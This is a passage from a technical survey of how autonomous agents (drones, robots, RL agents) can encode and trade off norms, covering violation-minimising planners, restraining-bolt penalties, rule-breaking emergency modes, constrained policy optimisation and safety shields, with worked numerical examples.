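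Cignarale derives a duty for Bethany to tell Alice about the allergy, under the condition that Alice then knows of it and ought to give the second drug. But the logic evaluates Bethany's choice before Alice acts, when Bethany considers two worlds possible, one with each drug. Their average value is $(0 + 40)/2 = 20$ whether she speaks or not. This logic counts tied actions as obligatory, so it implies that Bethany ought to speak and also ought to keep quiet. The condition favours speaking only because Alice can't learn of the allergy otherwise. To base Bethany's duty on the patient's chances, the calculation would have to include a prediction of Alice's response. If Bethany speaks, Alice will give the second drug, which is worth 40, and if she doesn't, Alice will give the first, which is worth nothing to this patient.

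## Planning when not every norm can be kept

An agent may be unable to keep all its norms even when it knows every relevant fact. A planner that looks for the policy most likely to satisfy all of them then can't choose between policies, because the probability is zero under every one. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) therefore built a planner that looks for the policy that breaks the norms as little as possible.

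### Suspending a norm step by step

Each norm is an LTL formula with a positive weight. Existing software translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads which basic facts hold at each step and changes state accordingly. The automaton for $G\,\neg\mathit{playground}$ needs only two states. It starts in "kept", moves to "broken" when it reads "playground", and stays there. A norm against interrupting somebody needs a state that records whether the person is still talking.

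The planner then combines the MDP with all the automata into a larger "product" MDP. A state of the product records the drone's cell and the current state of every automaton. Along with each ordinary action, the agent chooses "keep" or "suspend" for every norm. If it keeps a norm, that norm's automaton reads the step as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton ignores the step and the agent pays the norm's weight. The total cost is

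$$\mathit{Viol} = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \sum_i w_i\, s_i(t)$$

where $s_i(t)$ is 1 if the agent suspends norm $i$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, gives an equivalent description: for each norm, find the smallest set of steps that one would have to delete from the history to make the norm true of the rest.

The planner looks for regions of the product MDP in which the agent can stay forever while satisfying every automaton. It then uses value iteration to find the lowest-cost way to reach such a region and remain in it. This produces a set of allowed actions for each state. The planner uses the mission reward only to choose among these actions, so the norms take precedence over the mission.

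Suppose a drone is already in the air, there is no wind, and only two routes lead to the hospital. The short route crosses the playground at steps 2 and 3. The detour runs behind a hill, where the drone loses radio contact from step 2 to step 6, violating a second norm that requires constant contact. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty for the short route is $0.9^2 + 0.9^3 = 1.539$ times the weight of the playground norm. The penalty for the detour is $0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^6 = 3.317$ times the weight of the contact norm.

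| Weight of playground norm | Weight of contact norm | Cost of short route | Cost of detour | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 15.39 | 3.32 | Detour |
| 2 | 1 | 3.08 | 3.32 | Short route |

In the second row, the drone crosses the playground even though the norm against doing so has twice the weight of the other norm, because the detour would break that other norm for longer. The policy changes when the ratio of the weights passes 2.16. A designer choosing weights therefore has to consider how long each violation is likely to last as well as how bad it is.

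If the drone were still on the ground, it could keep both norms by never taking off. To prevent this, the designer would have to make timely delivery a norm too.

A norm that requires something to happen eventually needs careful wording, because suspending a step deletes it from the history, which can remove a violation but can't add a missing event. Suppose a robot ought eventually to visit each of two patients but can reach only one. No set of deleted steps makes both norms true, so the algorithm gives every policy the same maximum cost, and the norms' weights have no effect. The designer can avoid this by using deadlines. For example, the robot can suspend the norm "Whenever it is noon, the robot has visited the patient" for the single step at noon.

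### A vacuum cleaner with four norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the planner on a simulated robot that cleans two rooms while a person wanders between them and makes messes. It had up to four norms:

- keep all the rooms clean (weight 1)
- don't talk to people while they are speaking (weight 5)
- don't get damaged (weight 200)
- don't injure people or allow them to be injured (weight 40,000)

The discount factor was 0.99. With only the cleaning norm, the robot still couldn't comply all the time, because the person kept making messes and the battery ran down. It cleaned for as long as it could and then suspended the norm to recharge, since a flat battery would have meant suspending the norm forever.

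The other three scenarios set norms against each other:

| Situation | Cost of the robot's choice | Cost of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but soon dries up | Wait: 2.97 | Vacuum it: 200 |
| Broken glass, and the robot can't warn the person | Vacuum it: 200 | Ignore it for one step: 5,001 |
| Broken glass, and the robot can interrupt a phone call to warn the person | Warn, then leave the glass: 103.96 | Vacuum it: 200 |

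Waiting for the puddle to dry takes three steps, for a total penalty of $1 + 0.99 + 0.9801$. Ignoring the glass for one step carries a penalty of 1 for the dirty room and 5,000 for the 12.5% chance that the person walks in. In the last scenario, the penalty for leaving the glass on the floor forever is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The remaining 3.96 is for the interruption, since there is an 80% chance that the person is still on the phone when the robot arrives.

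These are sensible choices, but the last one depends on the discount factor as much as on the weights. With 0.995 instead of 0.99, the penalty for a permanently dirty room would be 200, and the robot would damage itself to remove the glass. Few people would expect a technical setting to determine whether a robot ought to do that. Discounting also makes the penalty for a violation smaller the later it happens, which gives the agent a reason to postpone it. Kasenberg and Scheutz call discounting debatable, but note that the obvious alternative, the average penalty per step over an infinite future, ignores temporary violations.

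The same two people chose the scenarios and the weights, so the test shows that the planner can reproduce their intuitions, but not that it would find the right answer in a new case. Kasenberg describes an algorithm that takes other people's observed behaviour and searches for the weights under which the best policy comes closest to it. These weights reflect the priorities people act on, which may differ from the ones they would defend.

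The computation this method needs also grows quickly, because each added norm doubles the number of keep-or-suspend combinations. With ten norms, each of the robot's movements has 1,024 versions.

### Weights, ranks and counts

A planner can compare policies by adding up weighted violations or by just counting violations. It can also rank the norms strictly and use a lower norm only to choose between policies that do equally well on every higher one.

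A scheduling program for hospital nurses shows how much this choice matters. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, penalize the program 5 points plus one per missing nurse for understaffing a shift, and 3 points for ignoring a nurse's preference. They made the second penalty lower because understaffing is a greater threat to the hospital's work. If a night shift needs three nurses and has only one, the penalty is 7 points. The program can avoid this by overriding other nurses' preferences to fill the shift, at a penalty of 3 points each.

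| Preferences overridden to fill the shift | Weighted sum | Strict priority for staffing | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fill the shift (6 against 7) | Fill the shift | Leave one nurse alone (2 against 1) |
| 3 | Leave one nurse alone (9 against 7) | Fill the shift | Leave one nurse alone (3 against 1) |
| 30 | Leave one nurse alone (90 against 7) | Fill the shift | Leave one nurse alone (30 against 1) |

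Each penalty looks reasonable on its own, but together the penalties for disappointing three nurses outweigh the penalty for badly understaffing a night shift, which is surely not what the hospital wants. Because this problem appears only when the penalties are added up, a designer should test the weights on whole schedules.

Weights can imitate strict priority if the number of minor violations is limited. If a schedule can override at most 200 preferences, the penalties for doing so total at most 600 points, so an understaffing penalty above 600 always outweighs them. Discounting can unintentionally have the same effect. The total penalty under the vacuum cleaner's cleaning norm never exceeds 100, so no amount of dirt can outweigh immediate damage to the robot. Interruptions can, because the penalties for 51 consecutive steps of them total slightly more than 200.

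Strict priority avoids this arithmetic, but it works badly when every useful action carries some risk. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Because any trip could end in a collision and staying in the garage can't, the car never leaves the garage, however small the risk or important the trip. A drone whose highest norm was to keep out of the playground would stay on the ground in high wind for the same reason.

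Counting violations is the least plausible way to compare breaches of different norms, since it treats an injury and an interruption alike. It makes more sense for repeated violations of one norm, where two collisions are worse than one. The most useful combination may be to count the violations of each norm separately and then compare the counts by rank or by weight.

### Learning to avoid violations

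Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner needs all the transition probabilities, but many agents don't have them and instead learn from rewards by trial and error. In 2019 De Giacomo and colleagues proposed a "restraining bolt" for such agents, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The designer writes requirements in a version of LTL for finite courses of events, and the agent receives extra reward when it satisfies them.

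Rewarding an agent for complying with a norm can backfire when the norm is conditional, as Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan showed in 2024 in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. The agent also complies whenever the condition is false, so it earns the reward at almost every step and collects more by making the game last longer.

Their example is a merchant who gathers ore and wood and sells them at a market. Each item earns 50 points when the merchant gathers it and 100 when it is sold. A norm forbids cutting wood, and the merchant receives $r$ points for every step at which it complies. Near the start is an area with bandits, where the merchant can linger for 15 steps before its injuries end the game. With $\gamma = 0.9$, there are two conditions on $r$:

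- For the merchant to leave the wood alone, $r$ must be more than $50 + 100\gamma^6 = 103.14$.
- For it to go to market instead of lingering among the bandits, $r$ must be less than 59.99.

No reward value satisfies both. If the reward for respecting the trees is large enough, the merchant would rather let bandits beat it up, because it isn't cutting wood while they do.

Neufeld and colleagues solve this with the normative restraining bolt, which replaces the reward for compliance with a penalty for each violation. The merchant then earns nothing by lingering, so there is no longer an upper limit. By the same calculation, any penalty above 103.14 makes the merchant go to market without the wood.

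The idea comes from Alan Ross Anderson, who proposed in the 1950s to define obligation in terms of necessity and a sanction. With $V$ for "there is a violation", $OA$ means

$$\Box(\neg A \rightarrow V)$$

or "necessarily, if not $A$, then there is a violation". A single $V$ for all norms can't show which norm the agent broke. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) describes a later logic that attaches the number of the broken norm to each violation, and this simple label is enough to deal with some of the paradoxes about duties after a breach. A normative restraining bolt similarly has a separate formula and a separate penalty for every norm. These are the ones from the merchant experiments:

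| Norm | Formula that triggers the reward or penalty | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Don't cut wood | $F(\mathit{tree} \wedge \mathit{cut})$ | $-100$ |
| Exception: you may cut wood if you have none | $F(\mathit{tree} \wedge \mathit{cut} \wedge \neg\mathit{haswood})$ | $+100$ |
| Stay out of dangerous areas | $F\,\mathit{danger}$ | $-5$ |
| If bandits attack you in one, hand over your goods | $F(\mathit{danger} \wedge \mathit{attack} \wedge \neg\mathit{unload})$ | $-120$ |
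| After leaving home, reach the market before sunset | $F(\mathit{home} \wedge (\neg\mathit{market}\ U\ \mathit{sunset}))$ | $-50$ |

Each formula has an automaton that detects violations. The automaton resets after each detection, so the agent incurs another penalty for a new violation but not for an old one.

The merchant loses 100 points for cutting wood, and the exception gives them back if it had no wood. The two numbers have to stay equal. If somebody later reduced the penalty to 80 but left the exception at 100, the merchant would gain 20 points for cutting its first wood, so the exception would encourage the cutting instead of just permitting it.

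The duty to hand over the goods is a contrary-to-duty obligation, since it applies only where the merchant ought not to be. A merchant that enters and surrenders its goods loses 5 points, and one that enters and fights loses 125. A learning agent can therefore distinguish lesser violations from worse ones, which it could not do when every non-compliant action had the same penalty. Graded penalties also help when norms conflict. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* had suggested a smaller penalty for breaking the weaker of two conflicting norms, so that the agent would have a reason to avoid situations where they clash.

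In the experiments, the merchant trained for 5,000 games under each set of norms. Without norms, it took the route with the most resources and fought the bandits. With the two norms about danger, it handed over its goods in the first dangerous area, which it had to cross, and avoided the second, although this meant gathering fewer resources. Without the reset, it would have entered the second area too, since it would already have lost the points for its first violation. With the norms about wood, it cut wood exactly once. With the sunset norm, it took a shorter and less profitable route.

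The experiments show that the encoding can express these norms on one small map. But Neufeld and colleagues found the penalties by trial and error, which gets harder as the number of norms grows. If a penalty is too small, the agent ignores the norm.

### Penalties computed from a ranking

A designer may know which norm matters most without knowing how large a penalty to set for breaking it. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) presents an algorithm that finds the penalties from the designer's ranking of the norms. It uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which an agent learns a separate value for each of several goals. The algorithm computes the policies that are best under some choice of penalties, picks the one that respects the ranking, and then finds the smallest penalties that make an agent prefer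 it.

In one test, the merchant's highest norm was to reach the market before sunset, and the lower one was to stay out of dangerous areas. It couldn't keep both, because every route to the market crossed a dangerous area. The algorithm gave the higher norm a smaller penalty (15.5) than the lower one (57.5). The merchant crossed the one dangerous area it couldn't avoid and stayed out of the other.

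The more important norm has the smaller penalty because a penalty only has to make up the difference between what the norm requires and what the agent would do anyway. The merchant already wants to reach the market, where it sells its goods, so a small penalty is presumably enough. Dangerous areas lie on the way to valuable resources, so keeping the merchant out of them takes a larger one. For the two norms about danger, the algorithm found penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, so the 5 and 120 found earlier by trial and error were higher than necessary.

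Because the agent learns a separate value for every norm, a designer can switch norms on and off without retraining it. In another test, the permission to cut wood took effect only after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, cut wood at the second and then stopped cutting.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that, if the norms don't conflict, the resulting policy minimizes the *discounted* count of violations of each norm. This is weaker than minimizing the number of violations. With $\gamma = 0.9$, two violations seven steps from now count as $2 \times 0.9^7 = 0.96$, which is less than one violation now, so the policy can break a norm twice when it could have broken it once.

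Computing the two penalties for the sunset test took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. In 2026 Neufeld and colleagues gave up exact computation and searched for good penalties by training many agents. They scored each result by

$$\zeta = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\mathit{reward}}{\mathit{maximum\ reward}}\Big] + \sum_i b^{\,\mathit{rank}(i)}\, \mathbb{E}[f_i]$$

where $f_i$ is the share of the possible violations of norm $i$ that the agent avoids. A higher rank means a more important norm, and $b$ determines how much more important. With $b = 10$, avoiding one percentage point more of the possible violations of a norm of rank 2 is worth as much as avoiding ten points more for a norm of rank 1. As $b$ grows, the ranking approaches strict priority. In tests with two conflicting norms, a larger $b$ brought only slightly better compliance with the higher norm, at the price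 of many more violations of the lower one.

The tests again used Pac-Man, in a maze with two ghosts and 55 food pellets. One norm prohibited eating ghosts. Another, ranked higher, required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before his score reached 100. A third required him to give up a turn whenever he ate one. These are the results for agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm for neural networks:

| Norms | Ghosts eaten per game | Games in which he ate none in time | Games won | Average score |
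|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 73% | 85% | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | 0.005 | – | 89% | 839 |
| Eat a ghost before 100 points | – | 6% | 83% | 1,441 |
| Both | 1.03 | 4% | 82% | 909 |
| Both, and give up a turn after eating | 1.10 | 3% | 90% | 1,030 |

With both norms, Pac-Man ate about one ghost per game, as the higher norm required, and then left the rest alone. He almost always gave up a turn when he had to. This is good evidence that penalties can keep violations to the minimum necessary in a fairly complex game.

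The result was much worse with DQN, another common algorithm. Under the two conflicting norms, DQN agents won only 18% of their games and failed to eat a ghost in time in 41%. They ate only 0.09 ghosts per game on average, so in at least half the games they neither ate a ghost nor broke the duty to eat one. Those games must have ended before the score reached 100. The agents may have just played badly, but a duty with a deadline gives an agent an incentive never to reach the deadline, which resembles the "norm avoidance" that Alcaraz warns about.

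### Breaking a rule on purpose

Sometimes the designer wants the agent to break a norm. An ambulance may have to drive through a red light, and an agent that can only comply cannot plan for this. In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, which builds on a shorter version from 2024, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) add penalties to a rule language for answer set programming. Each prohibition or obligation has a number of penalty points, which the agent incurs at each step where the rule applies and the agent breaks it. An action that breaks two rules incurs both penalties.

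Their main example is a car in a small town with 14 locations. Entering a street marked "Do not enter" costs 3 points, rolling past a stop sign costs 2, and speeding costs 1 to 3 depending on the excess. The operator sets one of two modes. In normal mode, the car first minimizes penalty points and then travel time. In an emergency, it does the reverse. For one trip, the two modes gave these plans:

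| Mode | Plan | Time | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Longer route, obeys the limits, waits for a stopped school bus | 67 | 0 |
| Emergency | Enters a forbidden street and speeds on all four stretches | 30 | 15 |

In an earlier system by Harders and Inclezan, emergency mode selected the plan with the fewest actions and ignored the rules. The car could drive past pedestrians on a crossing, and it might drive slowly, because speed didn't affect the number of actions. Tummala and Inclezan set a high penalty, such as 50 points, for breaking rules that protect pedestrians and children near school buses. They also add a constraint that excludes any plan incurring that penalty, so the car stops at the crossing even in an emergency. If harm is unavoidable, as in the "trolley problem", where every option kills somebody, the constraint would leave the car with no plan. The operator can replace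 the constraint with an instruction to minimize such harm before considering time or other penalties.

The emergency mode gives time strict priority over the ordinary rules, so the car would commit any number of ordinary offences to save a single unit of time. A third mode is more reasonable for most emergencies. The operator sets a deadline, and the car minimizes penalties among the plans that meet it. With a deadline of 70, the car in the example could obey every rule.

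The penalties also create odd incentives. The penalty for speeding reaches its maximum of 3 points at 20 miles per hour over the limit, so driving much faster than that adds no further penalty. In one emergency scenario, the car drove at 85 miles per hour in a 25 zone and then stopped for people at the next crossing. The constraint protects pedestrians only while they are crossing, and the planner has those times in advance. It doesn't use probabilities, so it treats the danger of approaching a crossing at that speed only as a speeding offence. A planner for real streets would need a model of risk like Kasenberg and Scheutz's.

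The planner took about 4 to 5 seconds per trip when the car could choose from six speeds, and 12 to 19 seconds with eleven speeds and more obstacles. That is fast enough for planning a route but not for reacting to traffic.

### Are these duties or prices?

All of these methods can seem to treat breaking a duty as acceptable if the agent takes the penalty. A driver who blocks a hospital entrance and pays the fine has still done wrong, unlike one who pays for a parking space. An agent that subtracts penalties from rewards treats the two cases alike, and will block the entrance whenever it gains more than the fine.

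In the merchant example, compliance is then fragile because it depends on the rewards. At current rewards, the penalty must exceed 103.14 to protect the trees, so a penalty of 110 is enough. If the rewards for gathering and selling wood doubled, the threshold would rise to 206.29. A merchant that adapted to the new rewards would then start cutting trees, even though a duty to leave them alone isn't supposed to lapse when wood becomes more valuable.

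One reply is that the penalty is only a tool for training. The ethical judgement lies in the ranking, and the algorithm from 2025 computes whatever penalties make the agent follow it. The penalties of 15.5 and 57.5 support this reply, since they don't measure how wrong the violations are. But they are correct only for the rewards and the map used to compute them. The designer has to recompute them when either changes, and may not notice the change.

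Neufeld and colleagues' example of the car in the garage suggests another reply, that an agent in an uncertain world has to accept some trade-off between its norms and its other goals. People accept such trade-offs too, since everyone who drives to work takes a small risk of hitting somebody. Weights only make the trade-off visible, so that others can object to it.

That argument is convincing for risks but less so for deliberate violations. Driving to work carries a risk of hitting a pedestrian, but no decent driver would hit one on purpose to save an hour. A designer could keep this distinction by applying strict priority to violations the agent chooses and weights to those it only risks. The car could then leave the garage, because leaving isn't choosing to collide. The designer would still need to limit how much risk the car may take, because otherwise it could drive at 85 towards a crossing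 as long as it didn't choose to hit anyone.

A penalty also differs from a price because it leaves a violation that may need explaining, whereas a driver who has paid for parking has nothing left to explain. Tummala and Inclezan's program lists each rule the car broke, the step at which it did so and the points incurred, so the violation stays on record and can create further duties, such as reporting it. Merhout and Inclezan use such records to explain decisions. When a user asks why a nurse has a certain day off, their program computes a new schedule without that day off and reports which rules the new schedule would break. In a survey of 12 people, nine understood each of two sample explanations at first reading, though five wanted more information about one of them.

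But a record doesn't stop an agent from violating a norm when the reward outweighs the penalty. If a norm should never be traded for reward, the designer can replace the penalty with a constraint and consider only policies that satisfy the norm, as Tummala and Inclezan do for pedestrians. In a world with chance events, the constraint usually has to be a bound on the probability of a violation, and the designer has to find the best policy within that bound.

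## Changing a policy so that it meets an obligation

When a norm limits the probability of a violation, correcting a policy becomes a problem of constrained optimization. Let $\varphi$ be the course of events that the norm requires and $\lambda$ the required probability. The designer looks for the policy that attains

$$\max_{\pi}\ V_\pi(s_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_0 \models_\pi P_{\ge \lambda}[\varphi]$$

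where $s_0$ is the starting state. In words, the designer wants the feasible policy that does best at the mission. For the drone, $\varphi$ is "never enter the playground" and $\lambda$ is 0.75. Under the penalties that Neufeld and colleagues use, a policy can make up for violations by earning more points. Here, a policy that keeps the drone out with a probability of 0.74 doesn't qualify, however many points it earns.

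Shea-Blymyer and Abbas proposed three ways to search for such a policy in 2024, and Makarova and Abbas proposed a different algorithm in 2025.

### Why the best policy may toss a coin

Suppose a drone has only one choice to make, between a safe route and a short one. The safe route always satisfies the norm and earns 0 points, while the short route satisfies it half the time and earns 10. If the drone has to take the same route on every flight and must satisfy the norm with a probability of at least 0.75, it can only take the safe route, so it earns nothing.

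If the drone takes the short route with probability $p$, it satisfies the norm with probability $1 - p/2$ and earns $10p$ points on average. The constraint allows $p$ to be at most 0.5. At that value, the drone earns 5 points on average and satisfies the norm with probability 0.75.

Without a constraint, randomizing never helps, because an average of two values can't be higher than the larger one. With a constraint, it can help by using up the margin of safety that the safe route leaves. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) notes that finding policies for PCTL formulas requires both randomness and memory, even for restricted kinds of formula. Makarova and Abbas consider only deterministic policies, on the grounds that a deterministic optimal policy often exists. That is true of the unconstrained problem, but in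 this example the restriction lowers the achievable value by 5 points.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas allow randomized policies, which give each action $a$ in each state $s$ a probability, $\pi(a|s)$. A program can therefore make small changes to a policy by adjusting these probabilities.

### Two gradients

The windy drone's policy consists of 64 such numbers, one for each of the four directions in each of the 16 cells other than the hospital. A gradient lists how fast a quantity would rise if each number increased slightly. The utility gradient, $\nabla V$, gives these rates for the expected reward, and the probability gradient, $\nabla f$, gives them for the probability $f$ that the policy satisfies $\varphi$. A program can compute $\nabla f$ by solving a system of linear equations.

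In the example with two routes, $V = 10p$ and $f = 1 - p/2$. The two derivatives are 10 and $-0.5$, so raising $p$ gains points and loses safety. The three methods combine this information differently:

- **Line search** starts from $\pi_\varphi$, the policy with the highest probability of satisfying the norm, and moves in a straight line towards the reward-optimal policy, $\pi^*$. It returns the best feasible policy on the line. In the example, it moves from $p = 0$ to $p = 0.5$.
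- **Average gradient** changes the policy in the direction $(\nabla V + \nabla f)/2$. In the example, this is $(10 - 0.5)/2 = 4.75$, so $p$ rises to 1 and the drone breaks the norm. If the designer had counted 100 points as one unit, the average would be $(0.1 - 0.5)/2 = -0.2$, and $p$ would fall to 0.
- **Alternating gradient** follows $\nabla f$ while $f$ is below the threshold and $\nabla V$ otherwise. In the example, $p$ moves to 0.5 and then hovers around it, whatever the units.

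Averaging is a poor way to enforce a norm because the result depends on how the designer measures reward. The alternating rule resembles one from *CRPO* (2020), which switches between raising the reward and reducing any current constraint violation. *CRPO* proves convergence for constraints on expected totals, such as a limit on average fuel use, while Shea-Blymyer and Abbas present their methods for PCTL as heuristics.

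### The drone takes a detour

They tested all three on the windy drone. With the rewards in this version, the original policy has an expected utility of 142 and almost always crosses the playground. The shortest detour is almost twice as long as the route across the playground, and no policy can keep the drone out with a probability above 0.998.

| Policy | Probability of staying out | Expected utility |
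|---|---|---|
| Original | Near 0 | 142 |
| Line search | Near 1 | About 110 |
| Average gradient | Near 1 | Just under 110 |
| Alternating gradient | About 0.75 | Almost 120 |

The alternating gradient does best because it stops increasing safety once the policy reaches the threshold. The probability oscillates around 0.75, so a designer should save a policy when the probability is above the threshold and confirm the result with a model checker. The method also needs only one gradient per update. In another test, updating only the number with the largest derivative left the probability near 0.01, but updating 16 or more of the 64 numbers brought it to 0.75 at every learning rate tested, with utilities between 107 and 119. This is encouraging for larger models, where computing every derivative takes longer.

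As the line search moved the policy from $\pi_\varphi$ towards $\pi^*$, the probability of staying out fell steadily, but surprisingly the utility also fell at first. Utility began to recover only after about 40 of the 100 steps, and the policy broke the norm at about step 50, so the best feasible policy on the line was its starting point. This is probably because the line mixes the two policies separately in every cell, so the drone chooses at random in each cell between going round and going straight, and follows neither route well.

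The drone could avoid this by tossing a coin once before take-off to choose between $\pi^*$ and $\pi_\varphi$, and it would only have to remember the result. If it followed $\pi^*$ on just under a quarter of its flights and $\pi_\varphi$ on the rest, it would stay out with a probability of about 0.75. Its expected utility would be about $0.25 \times 142 + 0.75 \times 110 = 118$, close to the result of the alternating gradient.

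But on almost one flight in four, this drone would fly over the playground on purpose. Another drone might take a route near the playground on every flight, with a 25% chance that a gust blows it over the playground. Both drones satisfy the PCTL formula, although parents would surely object more to the deliberate crossings. A designer who wants to rule out deliberate crossings has to restrict the drone's individual choices as well as the total risk.

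### A norm with a condition

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also gave the drone a conditional norm. It may cross the playground if it visits the checkpoint, where its cargo undergoes a safety check. They wrote this as

$$P_{\ge 0.75}[F\,\mathit{playground}] \rightarrow P_{\ge 0.9}[F\,\mathit{checkpoint}]$$

A policy satisfies this formula if it avoids the playground often enough or visits the checkpoint often enough, so they took one policy of each kind and kept the better one. The policy that avoids the playground was worth almost 120, and the one that visits the checkpoint was worth less than 40. They explain that the checkpoint policy does badly because it has no memory. If the drone could switch to the faster northern route after visiting the checkpoint, that policy would be the better one.

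The formula is weaker than the norm in words, because it compares two probabilities for the policy as a whole. A drone that crosses the playground on 70% of its flights and never visits the checkpoint satisfies it, since 0.7 is below 0.75. The hospital presumably wants to limit crossings with unchecked cargo:

$$P_{\le 0.1}[\neg\mathit{checkpoint}\ U\ \mathit{playground}]$$

This means that the drone has at most a 10% chance of entering the playground before it has visited the checkpoint.

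### Blocking unsafe actions

A gradient method changes a policy gradually, so an agent that has to act while learning may break the norm many times. A shield prevents this by blocking unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced shields for learning agents whose requirements are written in temporal logic. The shield doesn't depend on how the agent learns, but it needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

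Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as

$$\mathit{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\beta(s')$$

where $\beta(s')$ is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from $s'$. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. A "pre-shield" gives the agent the list of safe actions before it chooses. A "post-shield" waits for the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. If every action exceeds the threshold, the pre-shield allows only those with the lowest risk.

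Suppose the drone is next to the playground, and $\beta$ is 0.05 in each of the other three neighbouring cells. Flying towards the playground has a risk of $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.715$, and any other direction has a risk of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.145$. With a threshold of 0.25, the shield blocks only the flight towards the playground, so a gust can still blow the drone over it.

However, the calculation assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible after this action. Suppose that waiting beside the playground earns a point per step and carries a 10% chance that a gust blows the drone into it, while leaving is completely safe. The calculated risk of waiting is then 0.1, because the calculation assumes that the drone will leave at the next step. But the shield allows the drone to wait at every step, and if it waits for ten steps, it has a 65% chance of entering the playground.

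Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem by giving the agent a budget of risk. They add a "safety level" $q$ to the state, which is the probability of a violation that the agent may still run. When the agent acts, it also chooses a new level $q(s')$ for every state it might reach, under two conditions:

$$\sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,q(s') \le q \qquad \text{and} \qquad q(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

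The waiting drone starts with $q = 0.25$. Waiting once uses 0.1 and leaves $(0.25 - 0.1)/0.9 = 0.167$ if no gust comes. Waiting again leaves 0.074, which is less than the 0.1 needed to wait a third time with certainty. The drone can instead wait a third time with probability 0.74 and leave otherwise, which brings its total chance of entering to 0.25.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy within this budget satisfies the norm, and that the best such policy is also the best feasible policy if the program has the exact value of $\beta$. In principle, this fully solves the constrained problem for norms that only require an agent to avoid certain states. The safety level supplies the memory that an optimal policy may need. In their tests, shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout training, including in a Pac-Man maze with more than 100,000 states, where the limit was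 a 1% chance of being caught by the ghost. They usually learned somewhat more slowly than unshielded agents.

These shields require a model of how the world responds to the agent, or at least of the part that matters for safety. Pranger and Könighofer's software builds shields automatically but still needs that model. *ProSh* (2025) learns its estimates of risk from experience, so its guarantee depends on how accurate they are, and its theory is mainly about deterministic environments. The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) learns to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. In navigation tests, training was considerably safer than with shields that check one step ahead, and the agents did equally well at their tasks.

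### Removing the shield

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas combined a shield with the alternating gradient for agents that don't know the rewards in advance. They generated 24 random 12-by-12 grids, each with 10 impassable cells, 10 pits worth $-10$, 10 coins worth 5 and a goal worth 10. The agent's probability of avoiding all coins had to be above 0.75, a norm they chose because it conflicts with the mission. The agent started with a random policy and guesses about the rewards, and updated both after each run of 100 steps.

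According to the paper's text, the agents' probability of compliance approaches the threshold of 0.75, but according to the graph's caption, it levels out below a "threshold of 0.70". If the caption is right about the plateau, the average agent never met its obligation. The experiment shows that the method moves policies toward compliance when rewards are unknown, but not that it reliably makes them feasible.

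They also trained shielded agents using only the utility gradient. These agents never took a forbidden action during training, but without the shield their probability of compliance would have been below 0.2 on average. Because the shield blocked the forbidden actions, nothing in training made the policy less likely to choose them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that such an agent still needs its shield after training, whereas an agent trained with the alternating gradient could do without it. The second conclusion holds only for agents that have reached the threshold.

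*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found the same dependence in a two-player version of the game Snake. The shield blocked even slightly risky moves. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield and a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |

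Unshielded agents learn to avoid collisions by colliding, which is acceptable in Snake but not over a playground. The penalty helped only partly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes applying the shield with a probability that declines over time. The agent then experiences some of the consequences itself, so this method suits only norms that it may break occasionally.

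Adding a shield only after training has the opposite drawback. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) points out that the agent may have learned a strategy that relies on unsafe actions, so the shield's interference can hurt its performance more. The Pac-Man agent that had learned to win by eating ghosts had this problem when its supervisor stopped it from eating them. It is safest to use the shield both during and after training.

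### Improving a policy one state at a time

Makarova and Abbas's algorithm adapts policy improvement, a standard method that changes an agent's action in one state at a time. It handles norms of the form $P_{\ge \lambda}[\Phi\ U\ \Psi]$, such as "reach the hospital without first entering the playground", and works as follows:

1. Start with a feasible policy, which the program finds by maximizing the probability of $\Phi\ U\ \Psi$.
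2. Under the current policy, compute the value of every state and the probability $x_{s'}$ of satisfying the norm from every state $s'$.
3. Pick a state $s$. For each action $a$ there, compute $Y(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,x_{s'}$.
4. Keep the actions for which $Y(s,a) \ge \lambda$. If no policy could satisfy the norm from $s$, keep all actions.
5. Switch to the remaining action with the highest value if this improves utility.
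6. Move to the next state, and stop when a full pass changes nothing.

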